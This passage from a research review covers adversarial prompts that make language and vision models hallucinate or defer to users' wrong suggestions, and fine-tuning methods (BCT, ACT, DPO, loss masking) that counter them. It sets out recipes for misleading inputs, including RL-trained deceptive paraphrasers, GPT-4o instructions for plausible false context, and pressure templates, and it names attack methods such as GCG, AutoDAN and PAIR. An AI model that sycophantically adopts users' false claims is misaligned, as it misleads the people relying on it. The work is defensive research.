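SECA needs the probability of a particular wrong answer, so it suits multiple-choice questions best. Sharma and colleagues adapted it to free-form answers in two ways. For open models, the search maximises the probability of the reply "Unable to answer". For models that don't reveal probabilities, another model scores each answer for signs of hallucination, and the search maximises that score. On one dataset, the second version reduced the share of GPT-5-mini's answers that were faithful to the supplied document from 72% to 22%.

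Some of these failures are not hallucinations in the sense used here. When the target was "Unable to answer", 56.4% of the successful rewordings made the model refuse, hedge or say it lacked information, compared with 22.7% without that target. The dataset that produced GPT-5-mini's large drop also supplies deliberately false documents, so an answer that departs from the document may be true. Anyone using such prompts for training would first have to separate the hallucinations from the other failures, or the model might learn to repeat false documents.

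### Training a model to write paraphrases

SECA runs a new search for every question. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write misleading paraphrases directly. The model writes several paraphrases of the same question, each paraphrase receives a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. When rewarding wrong answers, Yu and colleagues used only questions that an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, so that a later error could be traced to the paraphrase.

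The reward has three terms:

- *C* is 1 if DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model acting as judge, decides that the paraphrase means the same as the original. If not, the whole reward is 0.
- *D* runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the paraphrases that pass by how much they differ from the others in the group, in both wording and embedding.
- *H* depends on how the ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-3B answers the paraphrase. It is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a wrong answer.

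The first stage of training uses only *C* and *D*, and the second adds *H*:

$$R_1 = C + D, \qquad R_2 = \begin{cases} C + D + H & \text{if } H \neq 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } H = 0 \end{cases}$$

The formulas give these rewards:

| Paraphrase | Answer to it | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the meaning | Any | 0 | 0 |
| Same meaning, least varied in its group | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| Same meaning, most varied in its group | Correct | 2 | 0 |
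| Same meaning, least varied in its group | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Same meaning, most varied in its group | Wrong | 2 | 4 |

In the second stage, a paraphrase gets no reward unless it both keeps the meaning and changes the answer. An untrained paraphraser would rarely do both, so it would have little to learn from. The first stage makes valid paraphrases common enough for the second to work. The partial score also covers answers that are broader than the reference or abbreviate it, so the paraphraser gets a small reward for causing an answer that is vague but not false.

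Yu and colleagues tested the result on questions that the answering model had answered correctly in their original form. They counted a failure only if the judge accepted the paraphrase as equivalent to the original. The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model.

| Paraphraser | Paraphrases judged equivalent | Correct answers lost, one paraphrase | Correct answers lost, any of five |
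|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| After stage 1 | 80.4% | 38.7% | 75.9% |
| After both stages | 87.5% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 93.2% | 41.8% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 97.7% | 50.8% | 84.5% |

Dividing the losses from one paraphrase by the share judged equivalent roughly estimates how often a valid paraphrase misleads the model. This is 47% for the untrained paraphraser and 52% after both stages, so most of the improvement came from writing valid paraphrases more often, and the rest from making each one more misleading. DeepSeek-V3, which was prompted but not specially trained, also reaches about 52%. The training may mainly be useful because it lets a small, cheap model do the work of a large one.

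The paraphrases also misled models that were not used in the training. GPT-5 lost 6–10% of its correct answers to a single paraphrase and 15–26% to at least one of five. Qwen2.5-3B, which was used in the training, lost 38–48% to a single paraphrase, depending on the dataset. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model on such paraphrases, which made its answers more consistent.

It is less certain that a user would write these paraphrases. The instructions suggest double negatives, nested clauses, unusual word order and archaic language, and ask for "confusing stylistic patterns". The reward includes terms for equivalence and variety but not fluency. Yu and colleagues examined whether long or complicated sentences alone explained the failures, and found that paraphrases that caused errors were similar in length and grammatical depth to those that didn't. But both groups came from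 the same paraphraser, which tends to lengthen questions, so the comparison doesn't show that either group resembles what users write.

### Writing prompts by instruction

Text like the sentence about ripening bananas adds material to the prompt, so a paraphraser can't produce it. *PerturboLLaVA* generates such text by giving GPT-4o instructions along with the image, the question and the correct answer. The procedure follows three principles: the text should be relevant to the image, so that it seems plausible; fit common knowledge, so that it draws on the language prior; and vary in structure and theme across examples.

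The instructions turn these principles into five steps:

1. Study the image, the question and the correct answer.
2. Write text that fits accepted knowledge but leads to a wrong conclusion about the image.
3. Make sure the text sounds natural and confident, and never says outright that something in the image is wrong.
4. Review the draft against these requirements and refine it.
5. Make the text as long, detailed and complex as possible.

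In a second round, GPT-4o checks again that the text conflicts with the correct answer without revealing it, stays connected to things visible in the image, and uses plausible reasoning.

In one result, the photograph shows brown and white cows and the question is what colour they are. The accompanying text includes the fact that dairy cattle often have black and white patches, as Holsteins do, and the colours of other breeds, but no claim about the cows in the photograph. The examples in the instructions are more direct. In the example text for a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the structure is described as resembling the tower but probably being a communications tower in a city like Tokyo or Seoul. This example names the correct answer, which the second round forbids. The procedure can therefore produce both true background knowledge and false claims about the image. A model may need different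 skills to resist each, since it should ignore irrelevant background knowledge but reject false claims.

The instruction to write at length also makes the prompts less natural. A person might mention that bananas turn yellow before asking about one, but few people would write a paragraph about cattle breeds before asking what colour some cows are. Such a passage looks more like a retrieved document or an encyclopedia entry than a user's message. Training on it may still help a model that often receives documents.

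GPT-4o also gets no feedback from the model being trained, so some of its texts may mislead that model and others may have no effect. The Adversarial Question Generator and SECA, by contrast, keep only prompts that changed the target model's answer. But GPT-4o's texts can be used to train any model, and generating them doesn't require repeated queries to the target. Relevance to the image still seems to matter, since in *PerturboLLaVA*'s comparison, texts written for the image reduced hallucinations more than random ones did.

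Prompts that apply user pressure are even easier to generate. A template such as "I think the answer is ___, but I'm not sure" can be filled with a wrong option from a multiple-choice question or a wrong answer from a language model. Different templates apply different kinds of pressure, from a tentative suggestion to a claim of authority. The sentences are short and resemble things users write, so naturalness is less of a problem. But if thousands of training examples share a few templates, a model may learn to resist pressure only when it is worded that way. To avoid similar overfitting, *PerturboLLaVA* randomly chooses the stock phrases around its misleading texts from many variants.

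Some projects can ignore naturalness because no model trains on the prompts. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs an instruction designed to provoke speculative descriptions, sometimes with a noisy image, to get a wide range of hallucinated outputs. They used these outputs to train a separate model to recognise unfaithful phrases.

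### How researchers check naturalness

The most common automatic measure is perplexity. A reference language model reads the prompt *x* of *n* tokens, and perplexity reflects how unlikely it finds each token given the ones before:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Liang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and counted only the amount above 60, to allow for small flaws in human writing. The average excess was 1.1 for the clean prompts, 0.3–1.1 for SECA and 308–1,255 for GCG.

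Sharma and colleagues compared GCG and SECA with other methods. They adapted AutoDAN, which replaces words with synonyms, and PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the question and revises it after feedback. They also tested the Semantic Representation Attack (SRA), which leaves the question unchanged and adds up to three tokens at the end. The table gives the median over 15 combinations of open model and dataset.

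| Method | Faithful answers lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, restricted | 5.0% | 695 |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 233 |
| PAIR | 18.0% | 73 |
| SECA | 33.3% | 99 |
| SRA | 45.5% | 61 |

Methods in which a language model writes the whole question gave more fluent and more effective prompts than those that swap single words. However, SRA, in the last row, has the lowest perplexity even though it adds tokens unrelated to the question. Perplexity is averaged over the prompt, so a few odd tokens at the end of a normal question barely affect it, although a person would notice them. The comparison also lacks perplexities for the original questions, so it can rank the methods but can't show how far each one departs from ordinary questions.

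Perplexity also doesn't measure meaning, so researchers check paraphrases by testing entailment in both directions, usually by asking a language model whether each question implies the other. These checks are useful, but they accept some rewordings that people reject. Liang and colleagues had two people judge a sample. Of the rewordings that the checker had accepted as equivalent, one person agreed with 77% and the other with 68%. SECA's reported error rate of zero for equivalence comes from the same checker that filtered its prompts, so it mostly shows that the filter was applied.

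Other human checks had similar results. Sharma and colleagues had two people review 150 examples. Their agreement with the judge on equivalence, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 for one and 0.64 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students rate each of 500 paraphrases. With one paraphrase per question, the students accepted 83% as equivalent, close to the 87.5% that DeepSeek-V3 accepted on the full set.

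Prompts that add an earlier turn or a misleading passage should instead be checked for whether the addition belongs in the conversation. Park and colleagues and *PerturboLLaVA* both include instructions to keep the additions relevant to the image, but neither reports measuring whether they are. The carrot question shows that such instructions don't guarantee relevance.

| Work | What should keep the prompts natural | Measured |
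|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A language model writes every rewording | Perplexity; equivalence, with a human check |
| Sharma and colleagues | Limits on word swaps, or a language model's rewriting | Perplexity; equivalence, with a human check |
| Yu and colleagues | A trained paraphraser with a reward for equivalence | Equivalence, with a human check |
| Park and colleagues | A VLM writes the question from a fixed template | Neither fluency nor relevance |
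| *PerturboLLaVA* | Instructions to GPT-4o and a second round of checking | Neither fluency nor relevance |

Thus, only the two methods in the table that produce misleading context for VLMs rely entirely on how the prompts were made to keep them natural. Work on a related task shows that more thorough checks are feasible. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual passages to test whether models can detect them. Several models scored each altered passage, and the researchers kept only passages that more than one model scored highly. They then assessed fluency with perplexity and had people verify that the samples were valid. The same procedure could screen misleading passages before training.

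Even those checks wouldn't show whether a real user would write the passage. The human raters in the paraphrase studies judged whether two questions meant the same thing or whether an answer was hallucinated. A more direct test would be to mix generated prompts with real users' messages, show people the image and the conversation so far, and ask them which messages real users had written.

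## How is a model fine-tuned on these prompts?

Adversarial prompt training follows the ordinary fine-tuning procedure but changes the inputs. It has six steps:

1. Take an existing set of questions and answers.
2. Insert misleading material into some of the prompts.
3. Choose the target, which is the output that training should make more likely.
4. Choose which tokens count towards the loss.
5. Mix in examples with clean prompts.
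6. Train the model.

For the first step, researchers often reuse data from the model's earlier training. *PerturboLLaVA* adds its misleading text to question-answering examples in LLaVA-1.5's training set and leaves the answers unchanged, so any difference from the original LLaVA-1.5 should come from the added text. Park and colleagues use about 134,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data and from five datasets that also supply their test questions. For text-only models, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) takes 10,000 prompts from three sets of science and reasoning questions and tests the model on different sets.

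### Inserting the misleading material

*PerturboLLaVA* places its text between the image and the question. Park and colleagues insert a whole exchange, consisting of a question and a VLM's answer, just before a randomly chosen turn of an existing conversation. For example, in a conversation about the photograph of the green banana, the model might read a turn about the table, then an inserted exchange about how bananas ripen, then a turn about the banana's colour.

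The words around the inserted text also matter. *PerturboLLaVA* compares four versions. The first warns the model that the text is misleading and tells it to ignore the text, the second only asks it to examine the image, the third gives no guidance, and the fourth uses random text with a warning. The table shows how the trained models described images when the prompt contained no misleading text. MMBench is a general test of VLM ability.

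| Text added in training | Captions with a false object | False objects among all objects mentioned | Caption length | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 54.2% | 15.0% | 100 | 67.3 |
| Relevant, with a warning | 36.1% | 10.4% | 89 | 68.9 |
| Relevant, with a request to examine the image | 33.6% | 10.2% | 82 | 67.8 |
| Relevant, no guidance | 32.3% | 10.6% | 78 | 66.5 |
| Random, with a warning | 52.4% | 15.0% | 99 | 67.4 |

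*PerturboLLaVA* concludes that stronger interference reduces hallucinations further but somewhat weakens general ability. The evidence for a further reduction is weak. Without the warning, fewer captions contain a false object, but the captions are also shorter, and the share of mentioned objects that are false stays between 10% and 11%. Most of the extra improvement therefore seems to come from mentioning fewer things. Some of the gain may be real, since the score on HallusionBench, a test of language-driven errors and visual illusions, rises from 47.5 with the warning to 49.6 with no guidance. However, random text also did well on that test, at 49.0, although it barely improved these caption scores.

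If the user's suggested answer is always wrong, a model can lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests. Chua and colleagues therefore choose the suggested option at random, so that it is sometimes correct and gives no information about the right answer. *PerturboLLaVA* lacks this safeguard because its misleading texts always point away from the correct answer.

To keep the model from learning to resist only one wording, Chua and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, added a negated version and varied the suggestion's position in the prompt. This training made GPT-3.5-Turbo follow other kinds of misleading cue, which were not in the training data, 37% less often. The reduction was only 20% with a single wording, compared with 12% from further training on the model's own answers to clean prompts.

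### How one misleading sentence changes the loss

In the invented green banana example, the sentence about ripening lowers the probability of "green" from 0.9 to 0.2, which raises the loss from about 0.11 to 1.61.

The misleading prompt also produces a larger training signal. A model gives every possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's score is *p* − 1, where *p* is that token's probability. This is −0.1 on the clean prompt and −0.8 on the misleading one, so the misleading example pushes the score for "green" up eight times as hard.

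If the added sentence does not mislead the model, the probability of "green" stays at 0.9 and the example teaches little more than the clean prompt would. Using prompts without first testing them on the model may therefore waste some of the training.

### Four training targets

So far the target has been the reference answer from the dataset, which is what *PerturboLLaVA* and Park and colleagues use. Let *u* be the misleading material, *v* the image, *q* the question and *y* the reference answer. The loss is then:

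$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid v, u, q)$$

Training on this target can correct the model's answers as well as make them consistent across prompts. If the model calls the banana yellow even on the clean prompt, training still pushes it towards "green". However, the method needs correct answers, and these also reflect the style and quality of their source. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call old answers stale and point out that training on a weaker model's output can make a stronger model worse.

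Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method of Chua and colleagues, avoids the need for correct answers. The original model, with weights θ₀, first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes the same answer, *ŷ*, more likely after the misleading prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid u, q), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid q)$$

Chua and colleagues worked with text only, so there is no *v*. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in half of their training pairs, where the target included both the reasoning and the final answer. In the other half, they asked for only an answer.

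BCT and training on the reference answer push the model toward different probabilities. Chua and colleagues sample *ŷ* from the model's own probabilities on the clean prompt, so in the invented example it would be "green" nine times out of ten. Averaged over many samples, the loss is lowest when the model also gives "green" a probability of 0.9 on the misleading prompt. With the reference answer, the loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1. BCT therefore preserves the model's original uncertainty and its mistakes. If the model usually calls the banana yellow on the clean prompt, BCT trains it to say "yellow" more reliably on the misleading one.

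Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which uses no answers at all. It compares the internal vectors, or activations, that the model computes while reading the two prompts:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in S,\; l} \left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(u,q) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(q) \right\|^2$$

Here *h* is the activation at token position *t* after layer *l*. The second term comes from the original model and stays fixed, so training moves the activations for the misleading prompt towards those for the clean one. The set *S* contains only the matching tokens at the end of both prompts. In the banana example these are the tokens of "What colour is the banana?", which follow the sentence about ripening. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match all positions, the model's behaviour diverged.

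Under this restriction, ACT may have few positions to train on when the user's opinion comes after the question, because the two prompts may share little more than the marker that ends them. Irpan and colleagues expected ACT to work less well against material inserted at the end of a prompt, but found that it still helped.

Before training with this loss, they checked that matching activations could work. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion from the user. The model resisted the suggestion 49% of the time. When they overwrote its activations throughout the prompt with those from the clean prompt, it resisted 86% of the time. Overwriting only one layer gave 65%. This intervention shows that the suggestion changes answers largely through the activations on the prompt.

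ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts but changed the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the activations on the clean and misleading prompts, while ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to answer the misleading prompt as it would the clean one without its activations on the two becoming more similar.

The fourth target is a preference between two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a grounded answer *y*⁺ and a hallucinated answer *y*⁻ to the same misleading prompt, and trains the model to favour the first:

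$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid v,u,q)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+ \mid v,u,q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid v,u,q)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^- \mid v,u,q)}\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Irpan and colleagues build the pairs for text-only models automatically, using the model's response to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its response to the misleading prompt as the rejected one. They describe this as a variant of BCT that also pushes the model away from its current bad answer.

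DPO rewards raising the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong answer's, so the loss can fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that before training the misleading prompt gives the correct answer, "green", a probability of 0.2 and the wrong answer, "yellow", 0.75, and that β is 0.1. The loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. If training halves "green" to 0.1 and cuts "yellow" to 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.60. The other three targets don't reward this outcome, because none of them depends on lowering the probability of a particular wrong answer.

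### Loss masking

In *PerturboLLaVA*, the misleading text is part of the user's prompt, and the model does not train to produce it. The inserted exchange in Park and colleagues' method is more awkward because half of it is an answer. Ordinary training on conversations includes the answer in every turn, so the model would also learn to produce the inserted ones. Park and colleagues prevent this with loss masking. If *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the whole conversation, the loss is:

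$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid v, x_{<t})$$

The weight *w*ₜ is 1 for tokens in the original answers and 0 for everything else, including the inserted answer. The inserted exchange stays in the model's context, so the model is trained to answer the next question correctly despite it.

Park and colleagues tested masking on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams. The table gives accuracy with no earlier dialogue and with three kinds of earlier dialogue: general questions that suit any image, random questions from another dataset, and adversarial questions from their generator.

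| Model | No dialogue | General | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% | 45.8% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Trained without masking | 32.8% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 29.8% |
| Trained with masking | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.0% | 47.8% |

With adversarial dialogue, accuracy is 47.8% with masking and 29.8% without it. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the unmasked model learning to produce out-of-context or harmful answers, which lead to more hallucinations later in the conversation. But even without earlier dialogue, the unmasked model scores 16 points below LLaVA-1.5. Adversarial dialogue lowers the unmasked model's accuracy by 9% in relative terms, compared with 16% for LLaVA-1.5. Training on the inserted answers therefore seems to have damaged the model's general ability to answer these questions, without making it more sensitive to dialogue.

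### Mixing in clean data

Training only on misleading prompts could make a model respond to every prompt as if it were misleading. Chua and colleagues therefore made half of their training examples ordinary instructions, with answers generated by the model itself. *PerturboLLaVA* modifies 160,000 of the about 665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training set and leaves the rest, roughly three quarters, unchanged.

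Park and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and measured accuracy on IconQA:

| Clean examples added | No dialogue | General | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 41.4% |
| 50,000 | 47.2% | 47.0% | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 100,000 | 45.8% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 45.6% |
| 150,000 | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| 200,000 | 49.8% | 44.6% | 48.0% | 46.4% |

Without added clean data, the trained model scored 41.4% with adversarial dialogue, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5's 41.2%, so on this dataset the misleading examples brought no improvement until clean examples were added. Park and colleagues conclude that some clean data helps but that too much introduces noise. The first claim is better supported than the second, because the scores vary erratically. For example, general questions are usually the mildest kind of dialogue, but they gave the lowest score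 in the first row.

The row for 150,000 clean examples also matches the masked model in the previous table in all four columns, so the two are probably the same model. Park and colleagues do not say whether the unmasked model was trained on the same clean data. If it was trained on none, the masked model to compare it with is the one in the first row here, and the benefit of masking under adversarial dialogue falls from 18 points to about 12.

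### How many misleading dialogues to insert

Park and colleagues also varied how many turns in each training conversation received a misleading exchange. The conversations averaged about four turns. For this test they trained only on LLaVA's 150,000 instruction examples, to keep the amount of data the same. The table shows accuracy without dialogue, then with adversarial dialogue, with the relative drop in brackets.

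| Exchanges inserted | Labelled GQA | Labelled IconQA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 44.2% → 35.6% (19%) | 55.0% → 40.4% (27%) |
| Two | 44.4% → 35.8% (19%) | 61.0% → 41.6% (32%) |
| One before every turn | 45.6% → 36.8% (19%) | 68.6% → 50.0% (27%) |

With more insertions, accuracy rises both under adversarial dialogue and without dialogue, and the relative drop between the two is almost the same with one insertion as with the maximum. The paper concludes that more insertions make the model more robust, but the models became better at answering the questions overall, with no clear change in how much the dialogue harmed them.

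The column labels may also be swapped. Reversing them would better match the scores elsewhere in the paper, where LLaVA-1.5 and the adversarially trained model score 56–58% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and 46–50% on IconQA without dialogue. The relative drops are the same either way.

These drops are larger than those of LLaVA-1.5, which had no adversarial training and lost 12% on GQA and 16% on IconQA in the main comparison. The experiment has no version with zero insertions, so it cannot show whether the insertions helped. But it suggests that the steadier results in the main comparison depend partly on the rest of the training data, which included questions from GQA and IconQA.

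### Training, and which weights to change

The training run is conventional. Park and colleagues make one pass through the data, and *PerturboLLaVA* changes the text in LLaVA-1.5's existing training stage without adding a stage. Generating the prompts can take more compute than training. Park and colleagues' generator takes about 50 seconds per example on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Generating one dialogue for each of 134,000 examples would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, or 670 with a compressed version of the generator.

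Researchers can also limit which weights change. Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention blocks, mainly to save memory. Their test of ACT on only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers lowered the share of wrong suggestions the model resisted from 64% to 60%. This suggests the early layers contribute to sycophancy too.

ALEAHallu goes much further and edits a single weight matrix in a VLM. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, describe the method. For image descriptions, it works as follows:

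1. For each of 4,000 photographs, collect two descriptions. One prompt asks for visible information only, and the other invites speculation.
2. Have GPT-4o score both descriptions. Keep the pair if the first has no hallucinations and the second has some, which left 2,091 pairs.
3. Run the pairs through the VLM and find the layer where the internal vectors for the good and bad descriptions are furthest apart. Select one weight matrix in that layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.
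4. Freeze the whole model and learn a prefix of five vectors that makes the hallucinated description as likely as possible.
5. Put this prefix before the ordinary question and train the selected matrix to produce the good description anyway.

The last two steps resemble the inner and outer steps of the min-max problem, but ALEAHallu goes through them only once. It learns one prefix for all images against the original weights and does not search again after the edit. The loss for the edit has two parts:

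$$L(W) = -\lambda \log p_W(y^+ \mid v, e, q) + \text{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid v, q)\,\|\,p_{W_0}(\cdot \mid v, q)\big)$$

*W* is the selected matrix, *W*₀ its original value, *e* the learned prefix and *y*⁺ the good description. The KL divergence measures how far the edited model's predictions on the clean prompt have moved from the original model's. This term serves a similar purpose to mixing in clean data. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

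They tested LLaVA-1.5 on the clean prompt "Please describe this image in detail" and removed parts of the method in turn. The last column shows what share of the objects in the picture the description mentioned.

| Version | Captions with a false object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.4% | 69.5% |
| Original model, asked to describe only what is visible | 45.8% | 78.5% |
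| ALEAHallu | 39.3% | 74.2% |
| Hand-written prefix | 48.4% | 78.0% |
| Randomly chosen layer | 55.4% | 78.4% |
| Without the KL term | 48.2% | 77.1% |
| With the KL term alone | 52.0% | 79.3% |

The full method reduced hallucinations the most, but a more careful prompt achieved over half of that improvement without training. The last row shows the result of training on the KL term alone, which should leave the model unchanged because the term is already zero before any editing. Yet this version scored 4 points lower than the original model on false objects and 10 points higher on real objects mentioned. Either the test differed from its description, or differences of this size can come from how the captions were sampled, which is a reason for caution about small differences.

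Choosing the layer seems to matter, since editing a random one had almost no effect. But the method may not find the layer responsible for hallucinations. Internal vectors generally get larger in later layers, so the greatest distance will tend to be there whatever the cause, and Hu and colleagues report that their method mostly selected later layers. Comparing the selected layer with a random late one would have been a better test.

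Results on other models were mixed. On LLaVA-NeXT, a stronger model, the share of captions with a false object fell from 40.4% to 34.4%, but a method that only changes how the model generates its answers reached 34.6%. The improvement reported for a third model, MiniGPT-4, is unreliable because all four figures for its baseline are identical to those for LLaVA-1.5.

Hu and colleagues also used POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture. In its adversarial version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture, so a language prior should be especially misleading. On photographs from MSCOCO, accuracy on this version fell from 80.8% to 80.2%, although it rose by more than 6 points on the two easier versions. On photographs from A-OKVQA, adversarial accuracy rose from 73.9% to 80.2%.

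### Do the training prompts have to be natural?

ALEAHallu's learned prefix consists of five vectors that need not correspond to any words. A model trained against it still hallucinated less on ordinary prompts, and did better than a model trained against a readable instruction such as "Please rely more on the LLM prior rather than the image content". This suggests that training prompts don't have to be natural to reduce hallucinations on ordinary prompts.

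The comparison with the hand-written prefix is less reliable than the 9-point gap suggests. Three of the four figures for that version, including caption length, are identical to those for the full method on MiniGPT-4, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error. Hu and colleagues also don't report results for a version trained on the same good descriptions without a prefix. Those descriptions come from a prompt that asks only for visible information, so the model may have learned from them to describe only what is visible, regardless of the prefix.

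More importantly, these tests contained no misleading text, so they don't show whether the edited model would resist a sentence about ripening bananas or a user who insists on "yellow". To resist those, a model has to distinguish useful statements from plausible ones that are irrelevant or false, and a fixed set of five vectors gives it no practice at this. The weak effect of *PerturboLLaVA*'s random text on captions also suggests that the text's content matters. Natural prompts are therefore the better choice for training a model to resist misleading conversation, although none of these studies trained the same model on both kinds and compared the results on real users' messages.

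## How well does it work in text-only models?

Fine-tuning usually makes text-only models' answers more consistent when the prompt contains a wrong suggestion or unusual wording. The effect on factual accuracy is smaller and less well measured. Almost all the evidence comes from single questions rather than conversations.

### Early work

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 billion to 540 billion weights. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true, and the model had to judge it correctly.

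The factual test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, every model except the smallest rejected close to 100% of them. When the user endorsed a sum, the models tended to endorse it too. After fine-tuning, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all the sums whatever the user said. The training data contained no mathematics, so the improvement carried over to a new kind of task, although the user applied pressure in almost the same way. The models' answers became more accurate as well as more consistent. But because every sum in the test was false, a model that had learned to reject all claims would have scored just as well.

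After training, the smallest model accepted every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had been guessing whether the training claims were true. Before training each model, they removed the claims it judged wrongly on the clean prompt, because a model can't learn that the truth is independent of the user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. But the filter keeps any claim that a model guessed correctly, so it does little for a model that guesses most of the time.

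The fine-tuned models also matched the user's view 4.7–10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones.

*Not One Belief* (2026) summarises another early paper, *Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie and colleagues, 2023), as finding that models waver when the user follows up with doubt, a denial or a misleading claim, even if the first answer was correct. Xie and colleagues also proposed a training method to reduce this.

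### Training on answers or on activations

Irpan and colleagues compared several training targets on the same task. They trained on science and reasoning questions in which the user prefers a wrong option, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. The test questions were therefore new, but the kind of pressure was the same as in training.

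The table compares BCT and ACT with DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. BCT trains the model on its own answers to clean prompts, while ACT matches activations. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer, and the second is its accuracy on clean prompts.

| Model | Before training | Old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
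|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

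BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, roughly 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the least room to improve, BCT reduced it by about 3 points and ACT by less than 1. DPO gave the best result on the smallest model and the worst on Gemini, where it increased sycophancy.

Fine-tuning on old answers gained only 3 points on average, and it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's clean accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. This is a harsh test of ordinary fine-tuning, because the old answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model. The experiment did not include a model trained on verified correct answers, so it is stronger evidence that poor targets do harm than that consistency training itself has an advantage.

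BCT changed clean accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, so the models did not learn or forget many facts in training. ACT lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points on Gemma 2 2B and Gemini. Irpan and colleagues do not report accuracy on the misleading prompts. The first figure in each cell measures only resistance to the user's suggestion, because a model that avoids the suggested wrong answer may still choose a different wrong one.

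None of these models could reach 100% on that measure, because they would sometimes choose the user's option even without being influenced. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gets 39% of the clean questions wrong. If those errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will choose the user's option 13% of the time by mistake, so its practical ceiling is 87%. This fits the 86% that the same model reached in the overwriting experiment. Relative to a ceiling calculated this way for each model, BCT removed about 30–45% of the effect of the user's suggestion.

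### Cues that were not in the training data

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used a measure that corrects for such coincidences. Their biased reasoning rate (BRR) subtracts the choices the model would have made anyway:

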